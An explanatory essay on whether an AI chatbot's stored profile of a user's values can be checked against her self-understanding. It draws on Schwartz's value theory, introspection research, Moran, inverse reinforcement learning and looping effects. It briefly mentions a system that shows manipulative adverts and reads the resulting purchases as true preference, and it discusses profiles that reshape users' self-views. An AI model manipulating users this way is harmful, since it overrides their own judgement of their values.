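# Checking an AI's profile of a user's values against the user's self-understanding, and how the profile can change that self-understanding

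## What an AI's profile of a user's values is and how it is made

A value profile is an AI system's stated or stored estimate of what matters to a person, and how much. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini keep information about a user between conversations, and the user can ask what they have stored.

Suppose a woman who has used ChatGPT for a year, mostly for job applications and music, asks what it has worked out about her. It replies that she is afraid of failure, especially when she faces a big career decision, that she likes Nirvana, and that independence matters more to her than security. She then has to decide whether this is right.

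The first two lines paraphrase real ChatGPT memory entries that Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, took from donated chat histories; the third is invented. The Nirvana line is the easiest to check. The real user had asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored that as a preference. A user who had asked because she was looking for a present for her brother would spot the mistake at once. The line about failure is harder to check, because she may remember two bad weeks before an interview and not know whether they amount to a fear. The third line requires her to compare two things she may never have weighed against each other, and no single memory can settle it.

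### Values, preferences and traits

Part of the difficulty is that the three lines are about different kinds of things. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) separates values (what a person thinks is important) from beliefs (what she thinks is true) and preferences (what she picks over something else). Liking Nirvana is a preference, while putting independence above security concerns values, the broad goals that guide a person across situations such as work and home.

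Traits also differ from values, because they describe how someone typically behaves. The best-known list is the Big Five (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). *PACIFIC* (2026), a paper on predicting what users will like, treats these traits as fairly stable tendencies that help to organise a person's many separate preferences. A person's traits don't always match their values. For example, someone may keep a tidy desk out of habit without caring about order, while someone else may care a great deal about order but live in a mess.

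The fear of failure doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. Dash and colleagues describe a continuum from passing moods to lasting traits, with a person's goals and commitments, called "characteristic adaptations", in the middle. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of personality measures, also places values in the middle. So the fear might be a mood that has since passed, or it might be a sign of a value. In that case, she could be ambitious, dread looking foolish in public, or want a safe income. The memory entry fits all three, so anyone inferring a value from it has to guess.

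### Schwartz's theory and its questionnaire

To guess someone's values systematically, a researcher needs a list of values to choose from. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed a widely used one. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) sets out three assumptions behind it. The first is that values are mental representations of goals, and that these goals serve needs all humans share: bodily needs, the need to coordinate with other people, and the need to keep a group alive. People in different cultures should therefore recognise the same values, even if they rank them differently.

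The second assumption is that values form a circle. Two values sit close together if a person can pursue both in the same action, and far apart if pursuing one gets in the way of the other. The third is that the circle is continuous. Neighbouring values shade into each other, so the number of divisions is partly a matter of convenience. Schwartz first divided the circle into ten values. Later research showed that people can reliably distinguish about 19, and the refined theory uses those.

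| Region of the circle | Values in it |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence-dependability (being someone one's own group can rely on), benevolence-caring (devotion to its members), universalism-tolerance (accepting people who are different), universalism-concern (equality and justice for everyone), universalism-nature (protecting the environment) |
| On the border | Humility |
| Conservation | Conformity-interpersonal (not upsetting others), conformity-rules (keeping to laws and obligations), tradition (keeping up cultural, family or religious customs), security-societal (a stable society), security-personal (safety in one's own surroundings) |
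| On the border | Face (protecting one's public image) |
| Self-enhancement | Power-resources (control of material and social resources), power-dominance (control of people), achievement (success by social standards) |
| On the border | Hedonism |
| Openness to change | Stimulation (novelty and excitement), self-direction-action (freedom to decide what one does), self-direction-thought (freedom to form one's own ideas) |

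Openness to change sits next to self-transcendence, which completes the circle. Openness is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. The invented line about independence and security concerns the opposition between openness and conservation. The three readings of the fear of failure correspond to achievement, face and security-personal. The distance between two values on the circle also roughly indicates how serious it is to mistake one for the other. Confusing the two kinds of self-direction is a small error because they are adjacent, but a profile that puts tradition where stimulation should be describes nearly the opposite of the person's values.

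Schwartz now measures the 19 values with the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, or PVQ-RR. It has 57 items, three for each value, and most people finish it in under eight minutes. Each item describes another person in one sentence. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* gives the example "It is important to her to care for nature", an item for universalism-nature. Respondents rate how much this person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Schwartz put four of the six answers on the "like me" side because people in his pretests used that side more.

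Schwartz uses portraits because he assumes only that people can recognise their own values when they compare themselves with someone else. An older questionnaire of his had people rate abstract words such as "equality" or "wealth", which works only if they have already put their values into words and can recall them. The portraits also leave out any setting, since values are supposed to hold across situations, though Schwartz accepts that a person's priorities at work or with family may vary around the general ones.

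### Centring

A value's raw score is the mean of its three items. People use rating scales differently, however. Some agree with nearly everything and others hardly ever go above 4. The usual correction is centring, which takes one subtraction:

centred score = mean of the value's three items − mean of all 57 items

Ana and Ben are two invented people. Ana tends to give high ratings, and her mean over all 57 items is 5.0, while Ben's is 3.0. Here are their answers for three of the 19 values.

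| Value | Ana's answers | Ana's mean | Ana, centred | Ben's answers | Ben's mean | Ben, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction-thought | 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | +1.0 | 5, 3, 4 | 4.0 | +1.0 |
| Security-personal | 5, 6, 4 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Tradition | 4, 5, 3 | 4.0 | −1.0 | 2, 1, 3 | 2.0 | −1.0 |

Ana gives tradition a 4 and Ben gives self-direction a 4. Centring shows that 4 is a low score for Ana and a high one for Ben. It also gives them identical scores on these three values, although Ana rated each one two points higher. Because each value has the same number of items, a person's 19 centred scores add up to zero, so one value can rise only if others fall. A centred profile can therefore show that Ana puts independence above tradition, but not that she cares strongly about both.

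Schwartz recommends centring because behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, so researchers should measure their relative importance (quoted in Borg and Bardi, 2016, *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*). GESIS, a German social science institute, gives similar advice for a shorter version of the questionnaire: use centred scores to compare priorities or to relate values to anything else. Centring removes each person's average rating, treating it as a habit of using the scale. Borg and Bardi are less sure that this average is noise. Someone who rates everything low may really not be guided much by values, and someone who rates everything high may be guided by them a lot.

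If an AI model rates a user one point too high on all 57 items, centring the scores removes the error. A user who sees the raw answers may still object that she doesn't feel that strongly about anything.

### Three forms of profile

Most users will only ever see a profile as written text. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, a profile can draw on past chats, saved notes, the user's standing instructions, files, and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory began in 2024 as a list of notes that the system wrote during a conversation, usually on a strong cue such as "remember". A background process now combines material from many chats and keeps revising the result.

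OpenAI lets users read a summary of their profile, ask follow-up questions and type in corrections, but it warns that the summary may leave out details and that the list of sources under a reply may not show every factor behind the reply. Claude's memory is a set of short topic files. Anthropic promises in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (August 2026) that users can see everything in memory and edit or delete any of it. Google promises a little less, saying that Gemini will "try to" point to the information it used so that the user can verify it.

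None of these companies sets out to measure values. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists what Claude's memory is for: the user's role, projects, colleagues, working style and so on. Values get in indirectly, through goals and worries that people mention. Some values are harder to capture because Claude doesn't store religious beliefs or politics by default. This is sensible for privacy, but it leaves out subjects where one would look for evidence of tradition or of concern for equality. Unlike the questionnaire's results, a stored sentence such as "User cares about family" has no number attached and doesn't show which values the user ranks below family.

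A model can also fill in the questionnaire on the user's behalf. Yun, Su and Wang had a model do this after people had chatted with a bot for about a month, in a study that used VAPT, their toolkit for examining how people judge an AI's interpretation of their values. The model receives the user's chat logs and the 57 items, then rates each item from 1 to 6 and gives a written reason. Researchers can convert these ratings into 19 centred scores exactly as they would for a person. If the user is shown the full output, as Yun and colleagues did, she can compare it with her own answers item by item.

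This form is by far the easiest to check, but the model and the user can give the same 5 for quite different reasons. She answers an item by deciding whether she recognises herself in a portrait, while the model has to predict her answer from what she happened to talk about. The six-point scale also has no option for "no evidence". If the user never mentioned nature in a month of chatting, any score the model gives for it is based on something else she said, or on what people in general are like.

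The remaining form of profile is unwritten. While a language model processes a conversation, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which may contain information about the user. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for this information in Llama-2-Chat-13B, an older open model. They had language models write thousands of conversations with made-up users of known age, gender, education and social class. Then they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict those four attributes from the activations. They also built a dashboard that showed the guesses next to the chat, with a percentage for each and arrows that let the user overrule it.

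Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, use a more elaborate method. They give a model a conversation, ask it multiple-choice questions about the user, and record the probability it gives each answer. Then they take its activations *h* at the end of the conversation and compress them from 4,096 numbers to 128, using *v* = *Ah*. A second copy of the model gets the questions without the conversation. The researchers add *Bv* to its activations and adjust *A* and *B* until it answers nearly as the first copy did. Since the second copy never sees the conversation, whatever it picks up about the user must have come through *v*. They don't consult the actual user, and they say explicitly that they want to find out who the model "believes" the user to be, which may differ from who she is.

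It is open to dispute whether such probes find a picture of the user at all. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) objects to the earlier work by Chen and colleagues that a program can predict the same attributes almost as well from the wording of the conversations, without a language model. If so, the probes' success can't establish that the model holds a picture of its user, though it doesn't rule one out. An ordinary user can't inspect any of this without a tool like the dashboard. The attributes studied so far are also mostly ones like age and education, along with some attitudes such as trust in AI, and not Schwartz's 19 values. A user has no document to refute a wrong guess about her values, as a passport would refute one about her age, so she mostly has to go by what she believes about herself.

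### The two questions

Psychologists call the user's beliefs about herself her self-concept, and what she says about herself, usually on a questionnaire, her self-report. The reply she got from ChatGPT leaves open whether anyone can validate a value profile against a person's self-concept, and whether seeing the profile changes that self-concept.

Checking a profile against a user's self-understanding is difficult because the profile can change that self-understanding. Suppose a woman who has stayed in the same job for nine years would have said she values security most. She asks ChatGPT, which says she values independence and points out that she has asked about going freelance three times. After thinking it over, she agrees. She may have recognized something true that she had been ignoring, or she may have been persuaded by a fluent explanation. She would agree in either case, and she might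 not be able to tell which had happened. Yun and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own study, noting that an explanation can sway users by its rhetorical force whether or not the underlying profile is accurate. They therefore treat what participants said as evidence of how the profile came across, not as proof that it was correct.

A careful study would collect the user's self-report before she sees any of the profile, so that the profile can't influence her answers. This doesn't show whether she or the profile is right when they disagree, or how to interpret it if she later changes her mind.

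In everyday use nobody takes the precaution, and the user and the profile can also influence each other. If she corrects the summary, it agrees with her because she wrote the correction, so the agreement isn't evidence that the system had understood her. If she accepts the line about independence and starts describing herself that way in later chats, the next version of the profile will be based partly on those chats. The profile and her self-report could then match closely even if the original guess was wrong.

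## Whether self-understanding can serve as the standard: arguments from philosophy and psychology

A criterion is the outside standard against which someone checks a measurement. The obvious criterion for a profile of a user's values is her own account of what matters to her. If a woman who has spent nine years in one job says she values security, and ChatGPT's profile of her lists independence instead, the profile is wrong by this standard. But psychologists have good evidence that people misjudge themselves, and some philosophers doubt that a person's values are the kind of fact she could misjudge in the ordinary way.

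### What people get wrong about themselves

In a study that looked like a consumer survey, 52 passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) concluded from this and similar experiments that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When asked for a reason, they give one that would plausibly cause such a choice. In another experiment, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" became more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Eight such pairs doubled the rate of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs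 but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

The most telling experiment compared people's reports about themselves with guesses by outsiders. Participants read a file on a job applicant, rated her, and said how much various facts about her had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would affect someone's ratings. The two sets of answers were very similar, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. Both groups were right about what influenced ratings of intelligence. For likeability, sympathy and flexibility, the participants' reports were almost unrelated to what had actually influenced their ratings, and the outsiders' guesses were no more or less accurate. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a report counts as evidence of introspection only if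 it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation.

They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, which limits how far the results generalise. Critics who reanalysed the applicant experiment found signs that participants had some access to their own reasons. The paper disputes how well people explain themselves, but accepts that they know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do.

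This matters for value profiles because people answering a questionnaire like Schwartz's report what is important to them, but not why. The criticism might therefore apply to "I stayed because security matters to me" but not to "Security matters to me." But people can infer that they value security from their explanation of why they stayed. If the woman looks back at nine years in one job and concludes that she must value security, she is using the same method as ChatGPT, though she has more data and a greater stake in the answer.

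The psychologist Simine Vazire developed the Self-Other Knowledge Asymmetry model to explain which of a person's traits they know better than others do, and which others know better. The model considers how easily others can observe a trait and how evaluative it is, meaning how good or bad it is to have. Talkativeness, for example, is easy to observe, while anxiety is mostly internal. The model predicts that people know their own internal traits better than others do, because only they feel them, and that others know their evaluative traits better, because people have too much at stake to judge themselves well.

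To test the model, Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person*, collected ratings of 165 people from themselves, four friends each and up to four strangers. To measure what the volunteers were really like, she had them take an IQ test, join a leaderless group discussion, and give a two-minute speech to stern-looking experimenters about what they liked and disliked about their bodies, according to WashU's *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010). Coders watched the videos for nervous movements of the hands and mouth.

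In the National Humanities Center essay *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), Vazire reports that people judged their own anxiety and self-esteem more accurately than their friends did, while friends were more accurate about intelligence and creativity. She found no difference for talkativeness and assertiveness, although the model predicts that others will be more accurate about visible behaviour. The friends' ratings were more flattering than the self-ratings, but they ranked people in roughly the right order. Vazire told the Association for Psychological Science that self-ratings on such traits were "all over the place", with some people guessing too high and others too low.

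Two studies suggest that the pattern is real but not strong. Beer and Vazire (2017), in *Evaluating the predictive validity of personality trait judgments*, recorded the daily lives of 87 people for two days and found modest effects. *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, by Vazire and Mehl, describes an earlier recording study in which self-ratings and ratings by close others predicted daily behaviour about equally well overall. People were better at predicting how much they argued, while their friends and relatives were better at predicting how often they went to class.

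Nobody in these studies rated values, so applying the model to a value profile is an extrapolation. The first property should favor the user, because how much someone cares about tradition is hard to see from outside. The second property varies across Schwartz's list. Few people would be embarrassed to learn that they care a lot about personal safety, but more would be embarrassed to learn that they care about power over others or don't care much about equality, and a friend or a machine might see those values more clearly. Vazire could check ratings of intelligence against an IQ test, but no equivalent test measures how much someone cares about equality, so the model would be hard to prove for values even if it holds.

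### When introspection helps

Nisbett and Wilson's participants were explaining themselves. In *When Does Introspection Bear Fruit*, Hixon and Swann (1993) suspected that describing oneself might work better than explaining oneself, and ran four small experiments with students at the University of Texas.

In one experiment by Hixon and Swann, 45 women rated themselves on five attributes, including intelligence and social skills, while a friend rated them separately. Half of the women had to remember an eight-digit number while rating themselves, which left them less attention for thinking about themselves. The average correlation between a woman's ratings and her friend's was 0.43 for these women and 0.71 for the others. Hixon and Swann checked whether the women without a number to remember had merely described a typical student, and found that they hadn't.

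In another experiment, 39 women with low opinions of their own social abilities each read two evaluations of themselves, one flattering and one lukewarm, supposedly written by trainee psychologists. Each woman was then given either 10 or 45 seconds to think about either what kind of person she was or why she was that way. Then she rated each evaluation's accuracy from −5 to +5. The table shows the average rating of the flattering evaluation minus that of the lukewarm one.

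| Question to think about | 10 seconds | 45 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of person am I? | +2.00 | −1.00 |
| Why am I the way I am? | +0.80 | +2.67 |

With more time, the women who thought about "what" stopped preferring the flattering evaluation, which didn't match how they had described themselves months before. The women who thought about "why" didn't improve, and if anything got worse. Hixon and Swann suggest that these women spent the time explaining the bad news away.

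In a further experiment, 40 men, again all with low opinions of themselves, had 10 seconds, 45 seconds or three minutes to think before saying which of two evaluators they would like to meet. The flattering evaluator led by 1.46 points after 10 seconds, 0.15 after 45 seconds and 1.64 after three minutes. These results are weaker evidence about accuracy because they measure whom the men wanted to talk to, and someone may sensibly prefer to chat with a person who likes him.

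The groups were tiny, with about ten people in each. Hixon and Swann also use "self-insight" narrowly, to mean seeing more clearly what one already believes about oneself. A woman who wrongly thinks she is dull would score as insightful for rejecting praise. So the experiments support self-report as a measure of self-concept, and only the agreement with friends suggests that it measures anything more.

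These findings suggest how to ask someone about a profile. A user who glances at ChatGPT's summary while doing something else will probably accept whatever flatters her. A summary that gives reasons ("you have asked about freelancing three times") invites her to think about why she is the way she is, the kind of thinking that did not help the women in the experiment.

### Reporting a value and avowing one

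All of this research treats a person's traits and attitudes as facts that she judges more or less accurately. The philosopher Richard Moran thinks this leaves something out. A man asked whether he believes it will rain normally considers the clouds and decides whether it will rain, rather than reviewing evidence about himself, such as whether he packed an umbrella. Moran calls a statement made this way an avowal. He contrasts it with a report, which a person bases on evidence about herself that a stranger could also use.

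A person can report a feeling without being able to avow it. Moran describes a patient in therapy who becomes convinced, from her dreams and behaviour and her analyst's arguments, that she feels betrayed by someone. Yet when she thinks about that person and what he did, she doesn't find that he betrayed her. She can report the feeling, perhaps with complete certainty, but she can't avow it. Moran claims that no amount of extra evidence would change this. Even if the patient could read her own mind perfectly, she would know about her feeling in the way she might know about someone else's.

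Philosophers use the term first-person authority for the special standing of a person's own word on what she thinks, wants or values. In the psychologists' account, this authority depends on knowing her mind better than others do, so someone who knew it better than she does could take over the authority. Moran agrees that people often do know themselves better than others do, but he thinks they also have a second kind of authority because it is up to them to make up their minds.

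Moran writes mainly about beliefs, intentions and emotions. To extend his argument to value profiles, we must also assume that valuing something is partly a commitment to give it weight in one's decisions. If so, when the woman asks herself whether she values independence more than security, she is partly asking which *should* count for more in her life. To answer, she would think about her mortgage, her boredom and what freelancing would be like. Her conclusion helps to make the answer true because reaching it is part of taking on the commitment, which ChatGPT can't do for her, though it may predict what she will conclude.

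Moran borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe that shows why a correct prediction doesn't overrule the person. A man says he is going to bed at midnight, and his wife replies, "You won't, you never do." She is probably right, but her forecast doesn't contradict the intention he has announced. She would contradict it only if she said she was going to stop him.

The word "partly" limits the user's authority. Saying "I value independence" doesn't make it true. Moran requires that the person actually regard independence as valuable, and she can't do that at will, just as she can't believe something at will. She also has to take the facts about herself into account when she avows a value. If she is known for changing her mind every month, her friends may fairly ask her to consider that before she announces a new set of priorities.

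Some entries in a profile aren't up to the user. She may judge that failing an interview would do her no harm and still be afraid of it. Values seem to support the objection that Moran makes too much of deliberation. Someone who has never asked himself whether tradition matters, but would be miserable if he missed his grandmother's Friday dinners, surely values tradition. Moran's argument works best for values that a person has thought about or is now being asked to think about, and a profile tends to prompt that thinking.

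It also complicates what it means for a user to agree with a profile. She may read about her three freelancing questions and think, "I suppose I must value independence." She is then reporting a value, which leaves her in the same position as the patient. Or the entry may prompt her to think about her work and decide that independence should count for more. She would tick "agree" in either case, so a study that recorded only the tick could not distinguish the two responses.

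### Self-deception and weakness of will

A hypothetical father says his family comes first. For two years he has accepted every evening meeting his firm offered, and he describes each one as an exception. An assistant with access to his calendar infers that he values achievement most.

A designer might avoid choosing between the values the father states and the values that drive him by giving him a separate list of each. The philosopher Georges Rey proposed something similar, distinguishing the attitudes people avow from the "central" attitudes that explain what they do. Moran objects that this makes the conflict disappear. If the father's stated devotion and his actual priorities were different kinds of attitude, he could have both without conflict. But they do conflict, because what he says and what he does both bear on the same question of what matters most to him.

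The assistant is therefore entitled to challenge him, and his word alone doesn't settle the matter. If he accepts the evidence, he will learn what has been driving him, but he will still need to decide whether to let it continue. Some cases that look like self-deception may instead be a simple lack of awareness. In *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn suggest that people more often fail to know themselves because much of the mind is inaccessible to consciousness than because they block out unwelcome thoughts.

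Weakness of will looks similar from the outside. Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop. A profile based on his bank records would rank excitement high and security low, and would predict that he will soon gamble again. That prediction may be accurate, but it would be a mistake to infer that he doesn't value stopping. If he didn't, his next visit to the casino would be an ordinary choice rather than a failure to keep his commitment.

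Moran points out that the gambler can cheat in two ways. He can ignore his record and insist that everything is different now, or he can use it as an excuse, telling his wife that she knows the odds as well as he does. A profile makes the second excuse easier. If an assistant told him that he had a 90% chance of relapsing, he could treat relapse as outside his control, stop trying to prevent it, and relapse again, which would add to the evidence for the prediction.

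So weakness of will undermines a person's account of his values less than self-deception does. The gambler still decides what he is trying to do, whereas the father may be wrong about what he has been trying to do all along. To tell them apart, an observer would want to know whether each man admits and regrets the gap between his words and his actions, which requires listening to him.

### Why behaviour can't replace self-report

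A system could ignore what people say and infer their preferences only from what they do. Economists call these revealed preferences. The corresponding method in AI research is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes behaviour and infers a reward function. This function represents what the person wants by giving a score to each action in each situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of watching is enough. They describe a person with three symbols:

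- π is her policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation.
- *R* is her reward function, meaning what she values.
- *p* is her planner, the procedure that turns what she values into what she does, including all her biases and mistakes.

A pair (*p*, *R*) fits her behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π. The argument then goes as follows.

1. Give the observer perfect knowledge of π. It can now predict everything she does, so further watching would add nothing.
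2. Choose any *R* at all. Some planner will fit it to her behaviour, because one possible planner ignores *R* and always outputs π. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no values whatsoever.
3. The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation, which Armstrong and Mindermann measure by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. But some absurd pairs are about as short as any pair can be. She might value nothing and just do what she does. She might value exactly the actions she takes, for their own sake. Or she might hate exactly those actions and always choose what she hates most. A program for any of these needs only π and a few extra lines.
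4. Take a sensible pair (*p*, *R*) and reverse both parts. The reversed planner, −*p*, treats any set of values as *p* would treat their opposites. So −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π. The behaviour is the same, and the program is hardly any longer.

Here is the last step for the woman who stays in her job:

She would stay if she valued security and chose whatever gave her the most of it, but she would also stay if she valued insecurity and chose whatever gave her the least insecurity.

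Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify a person's biases in detail. The fourth step doesn't depend on this, since simplicity wouldn't separate her values from their opposites even if the conjecture were false.

Nobody would believe the second line about the woman, because people share assumptions about what humans tend to want and how they tend to go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that they have to come from somewhere other than the behaviour. A chatbot relies on one when it reads nine years in one job as a sign that she values security. A different assumption would lead it to conclude that she wants independence but that dread of an irregular income stops her every time, and her friends might well believe that.

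The paper has a more lifelike example in which opposite motives lead to the same action. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will win, or she may want to charm him by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will. Any outcome of this hand that is good under one motive is equally bad under the other.

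Watching Alice in other games helps with an easier version of the problem, in which researchers assume a standard model of how she decides. Even then, several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, as Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple case, in which each action's reward equals the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This formula fits Alice's behaviour perfectly by treating whatever she does as what she likes, but it can fail when her circumstances change. The paper therefore suggests that experiments in different environments could narrow the possibilities. But such experiments tell a researcher about values only if he already assumes something about how the person decides. Without such an assumption, Armstrong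 and Mindermann's observer cannot determine the person's values even after seeing every environment.

The argument doesn't undermine prediction, because all the fitting pairs predict the same behaviour. It therefore doesn't matter for a music app, but it does for an assistant that gives career advice, because the two lines about the woman would lead to opposite recommendations.

Researchers can also look for assumptions weaker than perfect rationality. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes treating people as making good use of limited time and attention, so that a habit, for instance, may be a way to avoid the effort of planning. Armstrong and Mindermann thought this kind of approach extremely difficult in practice. Users who are still finding out what they like pose another problem. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies agents that improve with experience,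 and finds that for one broad class, an observer can in general learn only which action the agent prefers in each situation. The observer can learn much more with a more specific assumption about how the agent makes mistakes.

The natural source for an assumption about the woman is the woman herself. If she says that she is frightened of an irregular income and wishes she weren't, the friends' reading becomes much more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against simply adopting people's assessments of themselves, because these change with things as trivial as the order of the questions. This is a good reason to treat her word as fallible, but it doesn't give the observer an alternative.

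### People who change to fit the description

Trying to find out what a user values may change those values, though the discussion so far has assumed they stay fixed. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that classifying people often changes them. Unlike a quark, which behaves the same whatever physicists call it, a person who learns that she belongs to some category may start to think and act accordingly, or may rebel against it. The experts then have to revise their description of the category. Hacking called this the looping effect.

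One of Hacking's main examples was multiple personality. As the diagnosis spread in North America in the 1970s and 1980s, more patients came to show the symptoms it described, often with many more personalities than earlier patients had. Clinicians updated their picture of the condition, and the new picture shaped later patients. Hacking thought these patients were unhappy people who had found a way to understand their unhappiness and came to live by it. He didn't think they were faking.

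Hacking's loops involve whole categories of people and take years, but the loop between a user and her chatbot's memory involves one person and could finish in a few weeks.

The following invented numbers show how such a loop could work. A person rates the importance of security at 5 on a six-point scale, and her profile puts it at 2. In each round, she reads the profile and moves her rating 20% of the way towards it. The system then moves the profile 30% of the way towards her new rating.

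| Round | Person | Profile | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 4.40 | 2.72 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 4.06 | 3.12 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 3.88 | 3.35 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 3.71 | 3.55 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 3.64 | 3.63 | 0.01 |

In the first round she moves 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which takes her to 4.4. The profile is then 2.4 below her and moves up 0.3 × 2.4 = 0.72. Each round leaves 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the previous gap, so the two numbers converge on about 3.64. Anyone who compared them at that point would find perfect agreement, although she has moved from her original 5 and the profile from its original 2.

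The agreement would be just as perfect if the first profile had been a random guess. If the profile had started at 1, both would have settled at about 3.18. If she had never changed her view, the profile would have risen to 5, and if the system had never updated, she would have fallen to 2. Because the gap closes in every case, we can't tell from the agreement who was right.

Her memory may not help either. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own opinions, believing they had chosen to do so. The students' opinions shifted, but when the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinions as their old ones. The woman in the illustration might likewise sincerely say that security had always been about a 3.64 for her.

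Real people don't change their views of themselves by a fixed 20%, and many may not change them at all. Vazire writes that her group had not managed to change people's self-views with small doses of feedback. Experiments are needed to measure how much these views do change.

If valuing is partly a commitment, and she has thought about security and now gives it less weight, then the final number, 3.64, may accurately reflect what she values. The profile was still wrong when it showed 2. It could have become more accurate by changing her, and she might have reason to complain about that even if she is content with the result.

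### Four possible checks

If neither a user's word nor her behaviour is enough, a researcher can combine several imperfect standards and check whether they agree. Psychologists use this kind of evidence to judge construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is named after.

**Her self-report from before she saw the profile** would have preserved the 5 in the illustration, but it would also preserve her mistakes about herself. If she had wrongly inferred a love of security from nine years of inertia, an accurate profile would count as mistaken. Her answers would also vary somewhat from day to day, and an old answer goes out of date if she really changes.

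People who know the user may judge her more accurately than she judges herself on values that are flattering or embarrassing. But they can't directly observe most of what she cares about, they tend to judge her generously, and colleagues may know a different side of her than her family does. They have also spent years listening to her describe herself, so if her sister says the user values security, the sister may only be repeating what she has heard.

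Suppose ChatGPT's profile says that a user values independence, and six months later she goes freelance. Her choice could confirm the profile, or she could have lost her job. Even if she chose freely, many combinations of values and ways of deciding could explain the choice. If she has read the profile, it may also have influenced her. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative adverts, observes that they buy the product, and infers that they really like it. ChatGPT might likewise treat her choice as evidence that it had discovered a wish for independence, when the profile had created that wish.

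**Whether she endorses it after reflection.** Of the four standards, this one most respects her authority to make up her own mind, and it lets her correct a mistaken self-image. It is also the easiest to bias. A fluent explanation can persuade her, and thinking about why she is the way she is may lead her to whichever account she finds more pleasant. Even if she reflects well, her endorsement shows what she is now prepared to stand by, which may differ from what she valued when the system made its guess.

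## Studies that compare machine profiles with self-reports, acquaintances and behaviour

Psychologists have to judge most of their measurements without a perfect standard. They can't, for example, check an anxiety questionnaire against a person's true level of anxiety. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described a method for such cases, which they called construct validation. Researchers start with a theory of the thing they want to measure, work out what else should be true if the measure captures it, and check those predictions.

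Schwartz's circle of values provides predictions that can be used to test a profile. If the profile's scores for independence are accurate, users with high scores should tend to score low on tradition, and their friends should find them hard to boss around. If a prediction fails, either the profile or the theory may be wrong.

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added in 1959 that two measures can agree for reasons unrelated to what they are meant to measure. They recommended that researchers measure several characteristics by several methods and compare all the correlations. A correlation is 0 when two scores have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise and fall exactly together. Scores for the same characteristic should correlate well across methods, and better than scores for different characteristics do.

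In this invented example, 200 users have filled in a questionnaire and a chatbot has scored the same people from their chats.

| | Questionnaire: independence | Questionnaire: achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot: independence | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Chatbot: achievement | 0.38 | 0.42 |

The chatbot's independence score predicts people's answers about achievement nearly as well as their answers about independence, so the 0.45 is weaker evidence than it seems by itself. Perhaps the chatbot gives both values a high score to anyone who writes confidently. The 0.45 would be much better evidence if the 0.40 and 0.38 had been close to zero.

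The methods should also be as different as possible. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes a study in which observers rated people from their empty offices, and conscientiousness was associated with neatness. A questionnaire and a chatbot's profile are less independent of each other, because both usually depend on what the user says about herself.

### How unreliability limits agreement

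Even a perfect profile wouldn't match a questionnaire perfectly, because people's answers wobble from one day to the next. A measure's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people and not noise. If the noise in two measures is unrelated, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

The true correlation between two measures can't exceed 1, so the highest correlation a researcher can expect to see is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.72 and 0.78, this ceiling is √(0.72 × 0.78), or about 0.75. A researcher who observes a correlation of 0.45 can divide it by 0.75 to estimate that the two measures would correlate at 0.60 if neither had any noise. Psychologists call this Spearman's correction.

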